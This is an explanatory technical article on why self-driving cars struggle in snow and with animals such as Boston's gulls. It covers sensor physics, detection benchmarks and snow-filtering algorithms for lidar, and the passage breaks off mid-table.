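# Self-driving vehicles in snow and among animals: why they fail to see, why they stop, and how they get moving again

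## How a self-driving car decides to move, and what snow and gulls did to one in Boston

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and software, instead of a human driver, to monitor the road, choose a path and operate the steering, accelerator and brakes. Companies have tested such vehicles on public streets for more than a decade, and in some cities passengers can now hail one by phone. Snow interferes with the sensors, covers lane markings and makes the road slippery. Animals are also difficult for these vehicles because engineers have few examples to train the software on that show the postures and numbers in which animals appear in the lane. The cautious response to either is to stop. Stopping prevents most harm, but the obstacle may stay in the way, as snowbanks do and as gulls sometimes did in Boston in 2017.

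The car belonged to nuTonomy, a company that grew out of Karl Iagnemma and Emilio Frazzoli's robotics research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was an electric Renault Zoe, a small hatchback, according to the City of Boston's announcement of the tests (2016). *Reshaping Urban Mobility with Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), by the World Economic Forum and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), its partner in advising the city, dates the car's first autonomous mile in Boston to 4 January 2017. That drive took place in the Raymond L. Flynn Marine Park, an industrial park on the South Boston waterfront with light traffic, few pedestrians and many gulls. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, an employee who watches the road and takes control whenever the situation looks doubtful.

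The City of Boston's phased test plan (2017) required nuTonomy to log 100 miles in the park in daylight and dry weather, then another 100 that included night driving and rain or snow, before it could ask to test in a larger area. Before starting those miles, the company had to show, off the street, that a human could easily take over and that the car could make an emergency stop, alert the driver, brake automatically on detecting an obstacle, and manage basics such as keeping to a lane. Most of these requirements concern stopping or handing over control, and none covers setting off again after a stop, which was reasonable while a person at the wheel could do that by hand.

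### Three accounts of the gulls

Iagnemma, then nuTonomy's chief executive, gave the earliest account in a February 2017 interview with the Boston Globe, quoted in Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars*. He said the car could often ignore a single bird because it was so small, but a flock together "looks like a big object", so the company had to train the software to recognise birds. In the meantime, the car slowed down as it approached a flock, the birds flew off, and it drove on. The Drive's *NuTonomy’s Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* also reported the interview and treated the problem as easy to overcome.

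In a progress report published later in 2017, BCG attributed the difficulty to the cameras, which had trouble identifying gulls because a single gull looks different from a flock and nuTonomy had not encountered any in its earlier tests in Singapore. BCG listed gulls among several things the software still had to learn, along with Boston's articulated Silver Line buses and an intersection that other drivers habitually blocked. The report does not mention any standstill.

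That element first appears in the World Economic Forum report of June 2018, whose chapter on the pilot has three sentences about snow, followed by four about gulls. In this version, the birds stood in the street and did not fly away when the quiet electric car came near. The car detected an object and stopped completely, "creating a standoff". The engineers then programmed a small forward movement to make the gulls leave. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow*, from the same year, has the version most readers will have seen, with "unflappable" gulls and a car that creeps forward to startle them. The article quotes the Forum's report when discussing snow, and its gull story is so similar to the report's that it is hardly independent evidence.

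Iagnemma and BCG were talking about how the software identifies a flock, while the Forum was talking about the birds' behaviour, which would have held up the car even if the software had labelled every bird correctly. The accounts also differ on what the gulls did. In the February 2017 account they flew off as the car approached, but in the later one they stayed put. Both may be true, since the Globe interview came at about the end of the first 100 miles and the Forum places its story in the next phase. The slow approach may have worked on some birds and failed on others.

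The published accounts do not give the number of encounters, the length of the stops, the distance the car moved or the share of gulls that left. When the City of Boston (2017) wrote to Iagnemma on 24 April to approve a larger test area, it noted more than 230 autonomous miles without incident and asked for continued attention to emergency vehicles and construction zones, where safety drivers had taken over. Neither that letter nor nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2017) for that spring, which covers the last weeks in the Marine Park, mentions birds. The Forum and BCG worked closely with the city, so their story probably came from people who knew what had happened, but they were writing for policymakers and were loose with details (they date the April approval to March). The standoff is a credible anecdote with essentially one source, and it is still useful as a clear example of a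 car that did everything its designers asked and could not proceed.

### Three winters of snow

Boston gets about 43 inches (1.1 metres) of snow in an average year, and 110 inches fell in the winter of 2014 to 2015, according to BCG. The World Economic Forum wrote that nuTonomy's cars met some snowy days in February 2017 and that snow was one of the greater challenges, because it changes both the car's traction and what its sensors perceive. But nuTonomy wrote in its *Quarterly AV Testing Report* for the first three months of 2019 that it had "largely avoided snow" in the winter of 2017, did limited snow testing in 2018, and in its third winter drove in light snowfall with large snowbanks still on the roads. The Boston evidence is therefore mostly about light snow and the snowbanks left by earlier storms.

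The same report divides the difficulty into five parts:

- **Perception.** Falling snow blocks the sensors or otherwise interferes with them.
- **Landscape.** Snow on the ground changes the three-dimensional shape of the street. This matters to a car whose engineers have mapped the area in detail beforehand, as nuTonomy's had.
- **Traction.** The tyres have less friction to work with, and wheels can slip.
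- **Driving behaviour.** Other drivers skid, steer around snowbanks and stop following the marked lanes.
- **Object types.** Ploughs, salt trucks and snow blowers appear on the road, and the software has seen few of them.

A snow blower poses the same kind of problem as a flock of gulls. The other four snow problems have no counterpart in the gull story, which helps explain why the engineers could deal with the birds by adding one small movement, while nuTonomy expected solving snow to take "years".

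nuTonomy's *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2018), for the first quarter, listed eight kinds of situation in which safety drivers had taken manual control. The two caused by weather were flooded roads and large snowbanks that obstructed the lane. A year later, the list no longer included snowbanks but had added "weather conditions deteriorate rapidly". This change doesn't show that the cars had become better at handling snowbanks, because the lists don't give how often each situation arose and the winters differed. nuTonomy also told its drivers to err on the side of caution, so it expected many takeovers in cases where the car would have coped. That expectation is reasonable, but a takeover also prevents anyone from finding out what the car would have done. The company reported no collisions in either winter and no "unanticipated failures", a phrase that excludes the limitations it already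 knew about.

Optimus Ride, a second company in the Boston programme, had much the same problems. Boston.com's *If self-driving cars want to transform cities...* (2018) reports from the company's filings that its cars had trouble telling whether they were in their lanes on unplowed or partly plowed roads, and that sun glare off snowbanks and icy roads could also affect them.

### One gull, from sensor to brake

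A self-driving car goes through several stages of processing before it brakes for a gull in the road, and each stage can go wrong in its own way. nuTonomy's 2019 papers and its successor's later reports describe the main stages.

**Sensing.** *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presents a large set of driving data from nuTonomy's vehicles, which carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, together covering the full circle around the car. Cameras record colour and texture, which are most of what distinguishes a gull from a paper bag, but a single image does not measure distance. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and returns a cloud of 3D points. The nuScenes lidar had 32 beams (*Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2021), so only one or two might hit a distant bird. Radar uses radio waves to measure how fast things are moving, but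 is poor at identifying them. Snow degrades these sensors in different ways.

**Detection.** Perception is the software that turns all this data into a list of objects, surfaces and free space. Its detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns it to a category. Caesar and colleagues' annotators used 23 categories. The detector learns categories from labelled examples, so nuTonomy gave its detector more pictures of gulls. A single gull gets a small box, but a few dozen standing close together may be detected as one object as wide as a car, which fits no category. This is called an unclassified obstacle, meaning something in the way that the software cannot identify with enough confidence.

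**Tracking.** The software then links detections from one moment to the next, so that a gull detected a tenth of a second ago and again now counts as one gull, with a position and a speed. A gull standing on the asphalt has a speed of zero, so at this stage it looks just like a kerbstone.

**Prediction.** The car next estimates where each object will be over the following seconds. Iagnemma told the Globe that identifying the birds as birds gives the car "a better capability to predict what's going to happen next". A gull will probably fly if something large rolls towards it, but software that treats the gull as an unknown, stationary object would reasonably predict that it will stay where it is. Engineers have since begun to label animal behaviour in training data. nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 annotated pictures that includes snow scenes, records whether an animal is flying, according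 to the survey *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023).

**Planning.** The planner compares the car's possible actions and picks one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used on nuTonomy's cars. It uses a set of rules to rank possible outcomes from better to worse. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules are ranked by priority. This ranking is a pre-order, which means that two rules may rank equally or have no fixed ranking between them.

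Suppose, for example, that a car facing a gull has just three rules, in this order: hit nothing, stay in the lane, and lose no time.

| Outcome | Hits something? | Leaves the lane? | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | Yes | No | None |
| Swing round the gull | No | Yes | A few seconds |
| Stop and wait | No | No | As long as the gull stays |

Driving on would break the first rule, to hit nothing, and swinging round would break the second, to stay in the lane, so the car stops. The result is the same after ten minutes as after ten seconds, because no amount of delay under the lowest rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one. If the software recognises the gull and predicts that it will fly off when the car edges forward, the planner has a fourth option, which is better than waiting because it hits nothing, stays in the lane and takes only a few seconds. This changes the prediction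 and the list of movements the planner may consider, but not the rules.

Real planners have many more rules than this, and their designers worry about delay. Iagnemma told reporters in late 2017 that nuTonomy had programmed its cars not to wait too long at intersections. People lose patience with an overly cautious car or take advantage of it, he said, as quoted in Xconomy's *3 Lessons From NuTonomy & Lyft’s Self-Driving Car Rides in Boston*. Gulls can delay passengers in a similar way.

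**Braking.** Finally, the control software turns the chosen path and speed into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The friction coefficient between tyre and road limits how hard the car can brake and steer. This ratio is low on snow and ice, so the car takes longer to stop.

These stages have become less separate since 2017. The auto-parts company Aptiv bought nuTonomy late that year, and the business is now Motional, with Hyundai as majority owner. Motional has rebuilt its system around what it calls Large Driving Models, which replace many of the small models that each did one job. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said during the CES technology fair that the design sits "somewhere in the middle" between a collection of specialised models and a single end-to-end one (Tech Brew, 2026). Motional began carrying Uber passengers in Las Vegas, where snow is rare, in March 2026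 (Motional, 2026). Merging the stages can make the software cheaper to extend to new places, but a system of any design still has to detect the gull, predict what it will do, and choose a speed.

### When the car should not be driving at all

All of this assumes that the car is in conditions it was designed to drive itself in. Engineers call these conditions, which include roads, speeds and weather, the car's operational design domain, or ODD. Motional's *Quarterly Report for MassDOT & City of Boston* (2021) describes an ODD of urban streets at speeds under 35 miles per hour. Safety drivers routinely took over when the car approached a situation outside it. Heavy snow can put a car outside its ODD in the middle of a trip.

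A car without a safety driver then needs another fallback. MassDOT's *Memorandum of Agreement to Test Automated Driving Systems on Public Ways* (2020), the Massachusetts transport department's contract with testing companies, takes its wording from SAE J3016, the field's standard vocabulary. When an automated system leaves its ODD, it may respond by achieving a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue the trip. The usual example is pulling over and parking.

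The stop for the gull was different, although it might have looked the same from the pavement. The Zoe was on a permitted street, had detected an obstacle, and would have driven on as soon as the obstacle left. Nothing had failed, so the usual procedure for a breakdown would not have brought help. In 2017 the safety driver could take the wheel. An empty car would have to find its own way to proceed or rely on remote assistance, in which people at a distance respond to a vehicle's requests for guidance or propose a path, usually without steering it. nuTonomy was already working on a stronger form of remote assistance before its first mile in Boston. The City of Boston's announcement of the tests lists software for controlling a vehicle remotely among the company's products.

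## What falling and lying snow does to cameras, lidar and radar

Snow can interfere with a car's sensors by falling through the air, covering the sensors, or lying on the road and the objects the car needs to detect. Software can discard many of the false readings that falling flakes cause, but it can do little for a lidar with snow packed over its front, which needs a wiper or a heater. Neither remedy addresses snow lying on the road or on a parked car, where the readings may be accurate but the street no longer matches the car's map or its training examples. Published results often combine these effects into a single loss "in snow", which is part of the reason they disagree so much.

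### Lidar

A snowflake in a lidar's beam sends some of the laser light straight back to the sensor, which can produce a ghost point where there is nothing solid. This is backscatter, the light or radio energy returned by particles rather than by the object of interest. The flake also blocks part of the beam from reaching whatever is behind it (occlusion). Flakes all along the path scatter light out of the beam, so real objects return weaker echoes (attenuation).

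Farhani, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions*, describe attenuation with a range equation. If snow falls evenly along the beam, and leaving out a factor that matters only close to the sensor, the power that comes back from an object at distance R is

P(R) = C × β × e^(−2αR) / R²

Here C is a constant for the particular lidar and β is the reflectivity of the object. The division by R² applies in any weather, because the returning light spreads out. Snow changes α, the extinction coefficient, which is the chance per metre that a particle of light leaves the beam. The 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back. In clear air α is about 0.0000015 per metre, so the air removes only 0.03% of the echo from an object 100 metres away.

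If α is 0.01 per metre, a round number chosen for illustration, an object 20 metres away returns 67% of the light it would return in clear air. At 50 metres it returns 37%, and at 100 metres 14%. This α is slightly higher than the 35 decibels per kilometre (about 0.008 per metre) that the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives for a common type of lidar in heavy rain. At this α, a dark object that the lidar can only just detect at 100 metres on a clear day can't be detected beyond about 57 metres.

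Backscatter causes most of its errors much closer to the car. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models each flake as a small opaque ball and adds up the echoes from all the flakes in a beam and from the object behind them. The strength of each echo depends on how reflective its source is and what share of the beam it fills, and it falls with the square of the distance. The simulated lidar reports only the strongest echo, so if that comes from a flake, a ghost point replaces the real one.

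A snowflake close to a lidar can return a much stronger echo than a car farther away. The beam in the model widens by 3 millimetres for every metre it travels, so at 5 metres it is 15 millimetres wide and a 3-millimetre flake fills a fifth of that width. If the flake reflects 90% of the light that hits it and a car door 50 metres away reflects 20%, the flake's echo is about a hundred times as strong as the door's. At 30 metres, the flake fills only a thirtieth of the beam's width, and its echo is less than half as strong as the door's. A real lidar would give a smaller ratio at 5 metres, because flakes fill an even smaller share of a round beam and the receiver may not cover the whole lit area at that distance, but nearby flakes would still have a large advantage.

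Farhani and colleagues drove a car with a 32-beam lidar through two snowfalls and found that most of the echoes from snowflakes came from within 10 metres, in a rough dome around the sensor. In *DSOR*, Kurup and Bos (2021) found most of the snow echoes within 20 metres. In one of their scans, from Hancock, Michigan, with snow falling at 1.5 centimetres an hour, the echoes hid two oncoming cars, and a standard method of grouping lidar points into objects missed both. Snow can therefore cause false positives (reported obstacles that are absent or harmless) and false negatives (real obstacles that the system misses) in the same few metres of road, which a stopped car has to enter when it sets off.

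Farhani and colleagues concluded that this nearby clutter is a worse problem than attenuation. When they added simulated snow to a clear-weather scan of two cars and a cyclist about 10 metres away, the recognition software could no longer separate a car from the flakes around it. However, the software had been trained on data from a 64-beam sensor, which was a poor match for their lidar, and it labelled parts of the cars "unknown" even without snow.

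The two groups also model weakened echoes differently. The range equation treats snow as a thin fog that dims every echo according to distance. Hahner and colleagues dim only the beams that hit a flake, so most points in a scan stay the same and a few change drastically. Their model is probably closer to what the detection software receives in any one scan, while the range equation is useful for estimating the average loss of range.

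A lidar's wavelength may also matter. Farhani and colleagues cite several studies that found differences between wavelengths, even though most flakes are so much larger than the wavelength that snow should affect all lidars about equally. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* found shorter range, weaker returns and more points near the sensor during snowfall, and the effect appeared larger at 1,550 nanometres than at 905.

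### Cameras

Falling snow can obstruct a camera's view because a flake near the lens looks big. A flake 8 millimetres across and one metre from the lens looks as big as a gull 40 centimetres tall at 50 metres. Unlike lidar, a camera emits no laser light, so it has no backscatter from the flakes.

Snowflakes also blur in camera images because the car moves during each exposure. The test car in Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, had eight cameras with exposure times of 0.8 to 1 millisecond. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 17 millimetres in a millisecond, so a drifting flake appears in the side cameras as a streak roughly that long. An exposure ten times as long, which a camera might need at night, would make the streak about 17 centimetres long.

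*Prior-based Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Hazy and Rainy Conditions* (2019), which includes a small experiment on snow, treats a snowy picture as a clean picture plus a layer of snow.

The sum in that 2019 paper works for thin, half-transparent streaks, which software can estimate and subtract. It works less well for large flakes, which block the light from whatever is behind them, so subtraction cannot recover the background.

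Lying snow hides lane markings and reduces contrast, making trees, parked cars and even pedestrians harder to pick out by colour, according to *open source dataset for wintry conditions*, a post by Scale AI, which labelled the Canadian data. Detectors also do worse as snow covers more of an object, so *CF-YOLO* (2022) sorts 2,100 real photographs into four levels of difficulty by how much of each object is covered.

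White scenes are also hard to expose correctly. A camera sets its exposure largely by the overall brightness of the scene, and fresh snow reflects most of the light. If the exposure is short enough to keep detail in the snow, a dark coat or a tyre may come out nearly black. A longer exposure shows the coat but turns the snow uniformly white, hiding the edges of ruts and snowbanks. Direct sun makes both problems worse, as Optimus Ride found with glare off snowbanks in Boston.

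Steven Waslander, who leads a winter-driving research programme at the University of Toronto, says cameras perform worst of the three main sensors in precipitation. In Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, he says lidar mostly works but loses some quality, and radar is basically unaffected.

### Radar

Car radars mostly work at around 77 gigahertz, where the wavelength is about 4 millimetres, more than four thousand times that of a typical lidar. A snowflake is a large solid obstacle to laser light, but most flakes are about the size of a radar wavelength or smaller, and particles much smaller than a wavelength scatter the wave only weakly. Flakes are also mainly air and ice, and ice disturbs radio waves less than liquid water does. Wet snow weakens the signal more than dry snow because its flakes are larger and contain water.

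A 77-gigahertz radar signal loses about 6 decibels per kilometre in very heavy snow (10 millimetres an hour), according to an estimate in the 2021 survey. At that rate, 76% of the signal is left after the 200-metre round trip to an object 100 metres away, compared with 14% in the lidar example above. The flakes also reflect some energy back to the radar. According to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), the amount depends on the weather, the width of the beam and the length of the pulse, since a wider beam takes in more snow at once.

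Radar captures less detail than lidar. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) presents Korean driving data from an advanced radar that measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. The radar resolves about one degree sideways, or 87 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, while the lidars on the same car resolve 0.18 degrees, or 16 centimetres. A gull and the kerb beside it could easily fall into one radar cell. Simpler radars produce only a sparse list of points. On nuScenes, the driving data from nuTonomy's cars, *K-Radar* reports a best result of 4.9% for detectors using radar alone, against 69.7% for lidar. Paek and colleagues' own radar does much better because they keep the full grid of measurements, which takes up about 12 terabytes, compared with 0.6 for the lidar data.

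Sources disagree about whether ice on a radar's cover affects its performance. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that an ice layer has no impact, but that a film of water can bend the beam. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists snow and ice on the cover as a cause of signal loss. Liquid water may explain the difference, because slush contains a lot of it and hard ice almost none. If so, snow or ice on the cover could impair the radar more near freezing point than at minus 15 degrees.

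### How quickly snow covers a sensor

The front of a moving car collects snow much faster than the road does. Snow falls at roughly 1 metre per second, and a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour drives into it at nearly 17 metres per second. A vertical surface facing forward therefore meets about 17 times as much snow as the same area of road. When snow falls at 1 centimetre an hour, that surface would gather 1.4 centimetres in five minutes if all of it stuck.

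A lot of snow does stick to the sensors. Paek and colleagues photographed their car after five minutes in heavy snow, with snow over the front camera and the faces of the lidar and radar. *RADIATE* (2020), a radar driving dataset, reports that heavy snowfall can block the sensors within three minutes. Wet snow can degrade their readings even faster. In Aksoy's *Are We Ready for Snow-tonomous Driving?*, a presentation on the European research project ROADVIEW, two sets of readings taken 8.5 seconds apart show the lidar and camera deteriorating sharply as sticky snow builds up, and the radar deteriorating more gradually.

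At that speed, a car can leave a depot with clean sensors and lose much of its forward view before the first junction. Light snow is less of a threat, because Paek and colleagues saw little or none of it settle on the lidar. Sleet was the worst, because it froze into a layer of frost on the lidar's front.

### Measured losses

Researchers usually express detection performance as average precision (AP), a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are right. Two studies scored the detection of cars in several kinds of weather:

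| Test | Clear | Light snow | Heavy snow | Sleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahner and colleagues, lidar, PV-RCNN detector | 45.4 | 41.1 | 39.7 | – |
| Hahner and colleagues, lidar, PointPillars detector | 38.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 | – |
| Paek and colleagues, lidar, PointPillars detector | 52.3 | 40.6 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
| Paek and colleagues, radar | 49.9 | 50.6 | 44.5 | 41.5 |

The scores are comparable only within a study, because the two groups used different rules for counting a predicted box as correct. Hahner and colleagues tested seven detectors trained in clear weather, and each lost between 5 and 7.4 points in heavy snow. PointPillars, the only design in both studies, lost about a fifth of its score in their test and more than two fifths in the Korean one, even though the Korean version had been trained on snowy data. A likely reason is snow on the sensor itself, which Paek and colleagues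 blame for the missing lidar points in heavy snow and sleet.

Their radar result deserves some caution because the study has only four light-snow drives and seven heavy-snow drives, on different roads from the clear ones. Labellers also used the radar image to help place the box around a car when the lidar had no points on it, which may favour the radar a little. Still, the gap in sleet is so wide that neither problem is likely to explain all of it.

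A fairer comparison of clear and snowy weather needs the same car on the same roads. The original Canadian dataset, CADC, contains 7,000 labelled lidar frames, all snowy, from three days in and around Waterloo, Ontario. *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) added clear-weather drives by the same car from the same period to make a paired set, CADC+. A detector trained in clear weather scored 73.5 on clear drives and 64.2 on snowy ones. Training on snow instead raised the snowy score to 67.4, so part of the loss came from unfamiliarity, which more snowy examples could fix. But the snow-trained detector still scored slightly higher in clear weather (69.2), which suggests that snow also destroys information. For 21 of the 74 snowy sequences, the team found no close match on the same road and substituted a drive in a similar place or in a similar kind of traffic.

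Collections such as CADC+ contain little information about animals in snow. A sample of the snowy half of CADC+ contains about 82,000 labelled cars and three labelled animals, while the clear half has 46 animals.

### How mixed data can mislead

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) cite a much larger loss reported by Sun and colleagues (2024), whose vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow. Sun and colleagues pooled four datasets: CADC, RADIATE, the Boreas data from Canada, and WADS, which Kurup and Bos recorded in a part of Michigan that gets more than 5 metres of snow a year. Yang and Bos argue that because the datasets used different lidars, pooling them mixes up the effect of the weather with the effect of the sensor.

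For example, suppose a detector finds 70% of cars with one lidar and 50% with another, regardless of snow. If the better lidar recorded 80% of the cars in the light-snow data but only 20% of those in the heavy-snow data, and the other recorded the rest, the pooled detection rate would fall from 66% in light snow to 54% in heavy snow solely because the mix of lidars changed.

A similar problem probably affects tests that train a detector on one dataset and evaluate it on another. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a detector trained on KITTI, a widely used clear-weather dataset from a 64-beam lidar, scored between 6.8 and 18.4 for cars in the Canadian snow, depending on the measure. One trained on the Canadian data scored between 47.9 and 56.9. That gap is several times the nine points that Tang and colleagues found with the lidar held constant. The detectors and scoring differ too, so the whole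 gap should not be attributed to snow.

### When detection improved as snowfall increased

Yang and Bos analysed two collections separately rather than pooling them. Within each collection, detectors found cars better in heavier snow, which one would not expect from the physics.

Their first collection, WADS-3D, adds boxes around cars to the Michigan data. It has 30,104 labelled cars in 4,100 forward-facing frames, which they made by rotating 2,050 full-circle scans. WADS-3D comes from a 64-beam lidar and the second collection, CADC, from a 32-beam one, so they prepared the detectors differently. For WADS-3D they took detectors trained on clear-weather KITTI data and did not retrain them. For CADC they retrained the detectors on half of the frames with the flakes removed, then tested them on the other half with the flakes left in.

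They tested five detectors that organise lidar points differently. SECOND and Voxel R-CNN divide space into small cubes, PointPillars uses vertical columns, Part-A2 works from the points themselves, and PV-RCNN combines cubes and points. If all five gave the same result, it was unlikely to be caused by the design of just one of them.

Yang and Bos sorted the frames by snowfall, which they measured by counting the snow points in each frame. They found these points with two filters, one that picks out isolated points and one that picks out faint ones. WADS-3D frames had between 764 and 19,386 snow points, and CADC frames had between 142 and 4,447. Yang and Bos then set the boundaries between snowfall levels so that each level contained a similar number of cars.

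On WADS-3D, average precision (AP) rose with snowfall for all five detectors. On CADC, it varied more between snowfall levels but also tended to rise. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer missed cars, and false positives fluctuated but did not cancel it out.

Falling flakes still hurt detection. When Yang and Bos removed them from the WADS-3D test frames, AP improved by 6.72% on average, and the upward trend remained. The same filtering made almost no difference on CADC. They attribute this to the heavier snow and higher-resolution lidar in WADS-3D, which together produce far more clutter. That is plausible, but the different training makes it hard to be sure.

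They attribute the trend to cars in the snowier frames having more lidar points on them, which makes a car easier to detect. The correlation between snowfall level and average points per car was 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. On WADS-3D the cars were not significantly closer in heavier snow, so distance does not explain the extra points. Yang and Bos also trained a statistical model to predict which cars a detector would miss, and estimated how much each factor contributed to its predictions. The number of points on the car was the leading factor, or close to it, in both collections, while the amount of snow in the air contributed very little.

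Yang and Bos suggest that a car in heavy snow returns more points because a layer of snow makes it bigger and changes how it reflects light. Smooth paint acts partly like a mirror and can reflect a slanting laser pulse away from the lidar, whereas snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the lidar. They also consider that flakes beside a car may be counted as part of it, and that snow may smooth out a cluttered background. Their companion study, *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), compared snow-covered and clean vehicles using four lidars and found that the snow added points and strengthened the returns.

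The mechanism exists, but no one has shown that it produced the trend in the road data. Neither collection records how much snow lay on each car. Frames from the same drive also tend to contain the same cars, so a single storm on a street with large, well-placed vehicles could raise the scores for one level of snowfall. The CADC+ results also fit the explanation poorly. Tang and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of points per car in snowy and clear weather, but a coating of snow ought to have produced more points in the snowy half. Perhaps points lost to falling snow cancelled the gains, or only the heaviest snow leaves a thick enough coating.

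Simulations predict the opposite, a steady decline. In *Object detection in degraded LiDAR signals by synthetic snowfall noise* (2022), for example, larger and faster-falling flakes cast shadows that hide more of the scene. Such models add snow to the air but not to the cars, so they could not have produced the effect that Yang and Bos propose. The real-road results of Hahner and colleagues also declined with heavier snow, but their dataset has lighter snowfall than CADC or WADS, according to Tang and colleagues. It may also have less snow on the cars.

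Yang and Bos compared lighter snow with heavier snow and had no clear-weather frames from the same roads. Their finding therefore does not show that lidar works better on a snowy day than on a clear one, and it does not contradict the nine-point loss in CADC+. Their stronger point is that a score for "heavy snow" means little unless the testers also report how many lidar points fell on the objects, because a set of cars that are easy to detect can make a detector look robust.

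Yang and Bos also tested only cars, which have broad roofs and bonnets where snow can settle. They plan to study pedestrians and postboxes next, and say that for such small targets the losses in the air may outweigh any gain from settled snow. Settled snow would do even less to make a gull standing in the road easier to detect, and falling flakes would still hide it.

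## Clearing the sensors, filtering the data and finding the lane under snow

### Keeping the covers clear

In winter, a self-driving car must first keep snow off its sensor covers. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, describes how an automated cleaning system with heating elements keeps the sensors usable, so that a car can go on carrying passengers instead of pulling over.

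Heating a sensor window takes little power in moderate snow. If a car travels at 60 kilometres an hour through snow that falls at 1 centimetre an hour, about 14 grams of snow hit a lidar window 10 centimetres square in five minutes. Melting that snow takes about 16 watts, and replacing the heat lost to the wind takes several more. The meltwater is a bigger problem, because it can refreeze at the edge of the warm area and may disturb the radar. A wiper removes the water, but it is awkward to fit to a round lidar housing and tends to smear road salt. Air jets blow away drops and dry flakes but not frozen slush. Fluid jets dissolve salt and ice until the tank runs out. A car that works all winter probably needs heating and at least one of these other methods.

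The car also has to detect when a sensor is blocked. A covered patch of a lidar returns nothing or a cluster of echoes from a few centimetres away, while the beams on either side work normally. On a camera, the covered part of the picture stays the same while the rest changes as the car moves. Neither sign is conclusive, because open sky also returns no lidar echoes and a field of fresh snow can look as blank as a covered lens. The software can compare sensors (the radar may be tracking a van that is missing from the camera picture), or it can run the cleaner and check whether the picture changes. Until the cover is clear, the software should treat that part of the view as unknown, because if it takes missing echoes to mean empty space, snow over half the lidar's window will register as a clear road.

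When cleaning fails, the car can slow down, which also reduces the buildup, because its front collects half as much snow per minute at 30 kilometres an hour as at 60. It can also avoid manoeuvres that depend on seeing in the blocked direction, such as changing lanes towards a side whose camera is covered. If too little of the view is left, it has to stop. In 2019 Waymo wrote that it designed its cars to detect a sudden change such as a snowstorm and, if they could no longer drive safely, to come to a safe stop until conditions improved. Waiting makes sense in a passing squall, but it doesn't clear packed snow off a lidar, so a person may have to.

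### Deleting snowflakes from a lidar scan

A clean lidar still picks up ghost points from nearby flakes. Filters can remove these points because flakes, unlike solid surfaces, are usually isolated and return dim echoes.

The simplest distance-based filter counts the neighbours of each point within a fixed radius and deletes points that have too few. It fails at long range because the beams spread out, so even points on a solid wall end up far apart. In an early test on snow, this method deleted everything more than 18 metres away, according to *Design of Dust-Filtering Algorithms for LiDAR Sensors Using Intensity and Range Information*. Waslander and two colleagues published a remedy in 2018, dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), which widens the search with distance. Cao, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Filter Methods for Removing Falling Snow from Light Detection and Ranging*, give its steps:

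1. Measure the distance d from the lidar to the point.
2. Set the search radius R = β × α × d, where α is the angle between neighbouring beams in radians and β is a constant, which allows for surfaces that the beams hit at a slant.
3. Count the other points within R.
4. Delete the point if the count is below a chosen minimum.

Very close to the lidar, this radius would shrink almost to zero, so implementations set a minimum radius, as *Dust Filtering in LIDAR Point Clouds Using Deep Learning for Mining Applications* explains.

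Kurup and Bos's filter, DSOR, measures spacing instead of counting neighbours. For each point, it takes the average distance to a set number of nearest neighbours. It then calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those averages over the whole scan, and deletes a point if its average exceeds r × d × (μ + βσ), where r is another constant. Cao and colleagues print this last comparison the wrong way round in their description of DSOR, so code that followed it would delete the street and keep the snow.

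*LIORNet* (Park and Shim, 2026) describes low-intensity outlier removal (LIOR) as a two-step filter. The filter first marks every point dimmer than a fixed intensity threshold as suspected snow. It then restores the points that have enough neighbours nearby, since those probably belong to a dark surface.

A scan of 14 points can show how these rules work. Suppose the beams are 0.2 degrees (0.0035 radians) apart, as in Cao and colleagues' lidar, so they land 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 14 centimetres apart at 40. With β = 3, DROR's radius is about 1 centimetre for every metre of distance. DROR keeps any point with at least two neighbours within that radius. LIOR keeps any point with an intensity above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and restores a dimmer one if it has at least two neighbours within 20 centimetres. Apart from the beam angle, these are round numbers chosen to keep the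 arithmetic simple.

| Object | Distance | Points | Intensity | DROR radius | Neighbours of each point | DROR | LIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single flake | 5 m | 1 | 0.02 | 5 cm | 0 | Deletes | Deletes |
| Clump of flakes | 5 m | 3, 2 cm apart | 0.02 | 5 cm | 2 | Keeps | Restores |
| Pale car door | 20 m | 3, 7 cm apart | 0.15 | 21 cm | 2 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Black tyre | 20 m | 3, 7 cm apart | 0.04 | 21 cm | 2 | Keeps | Restores |
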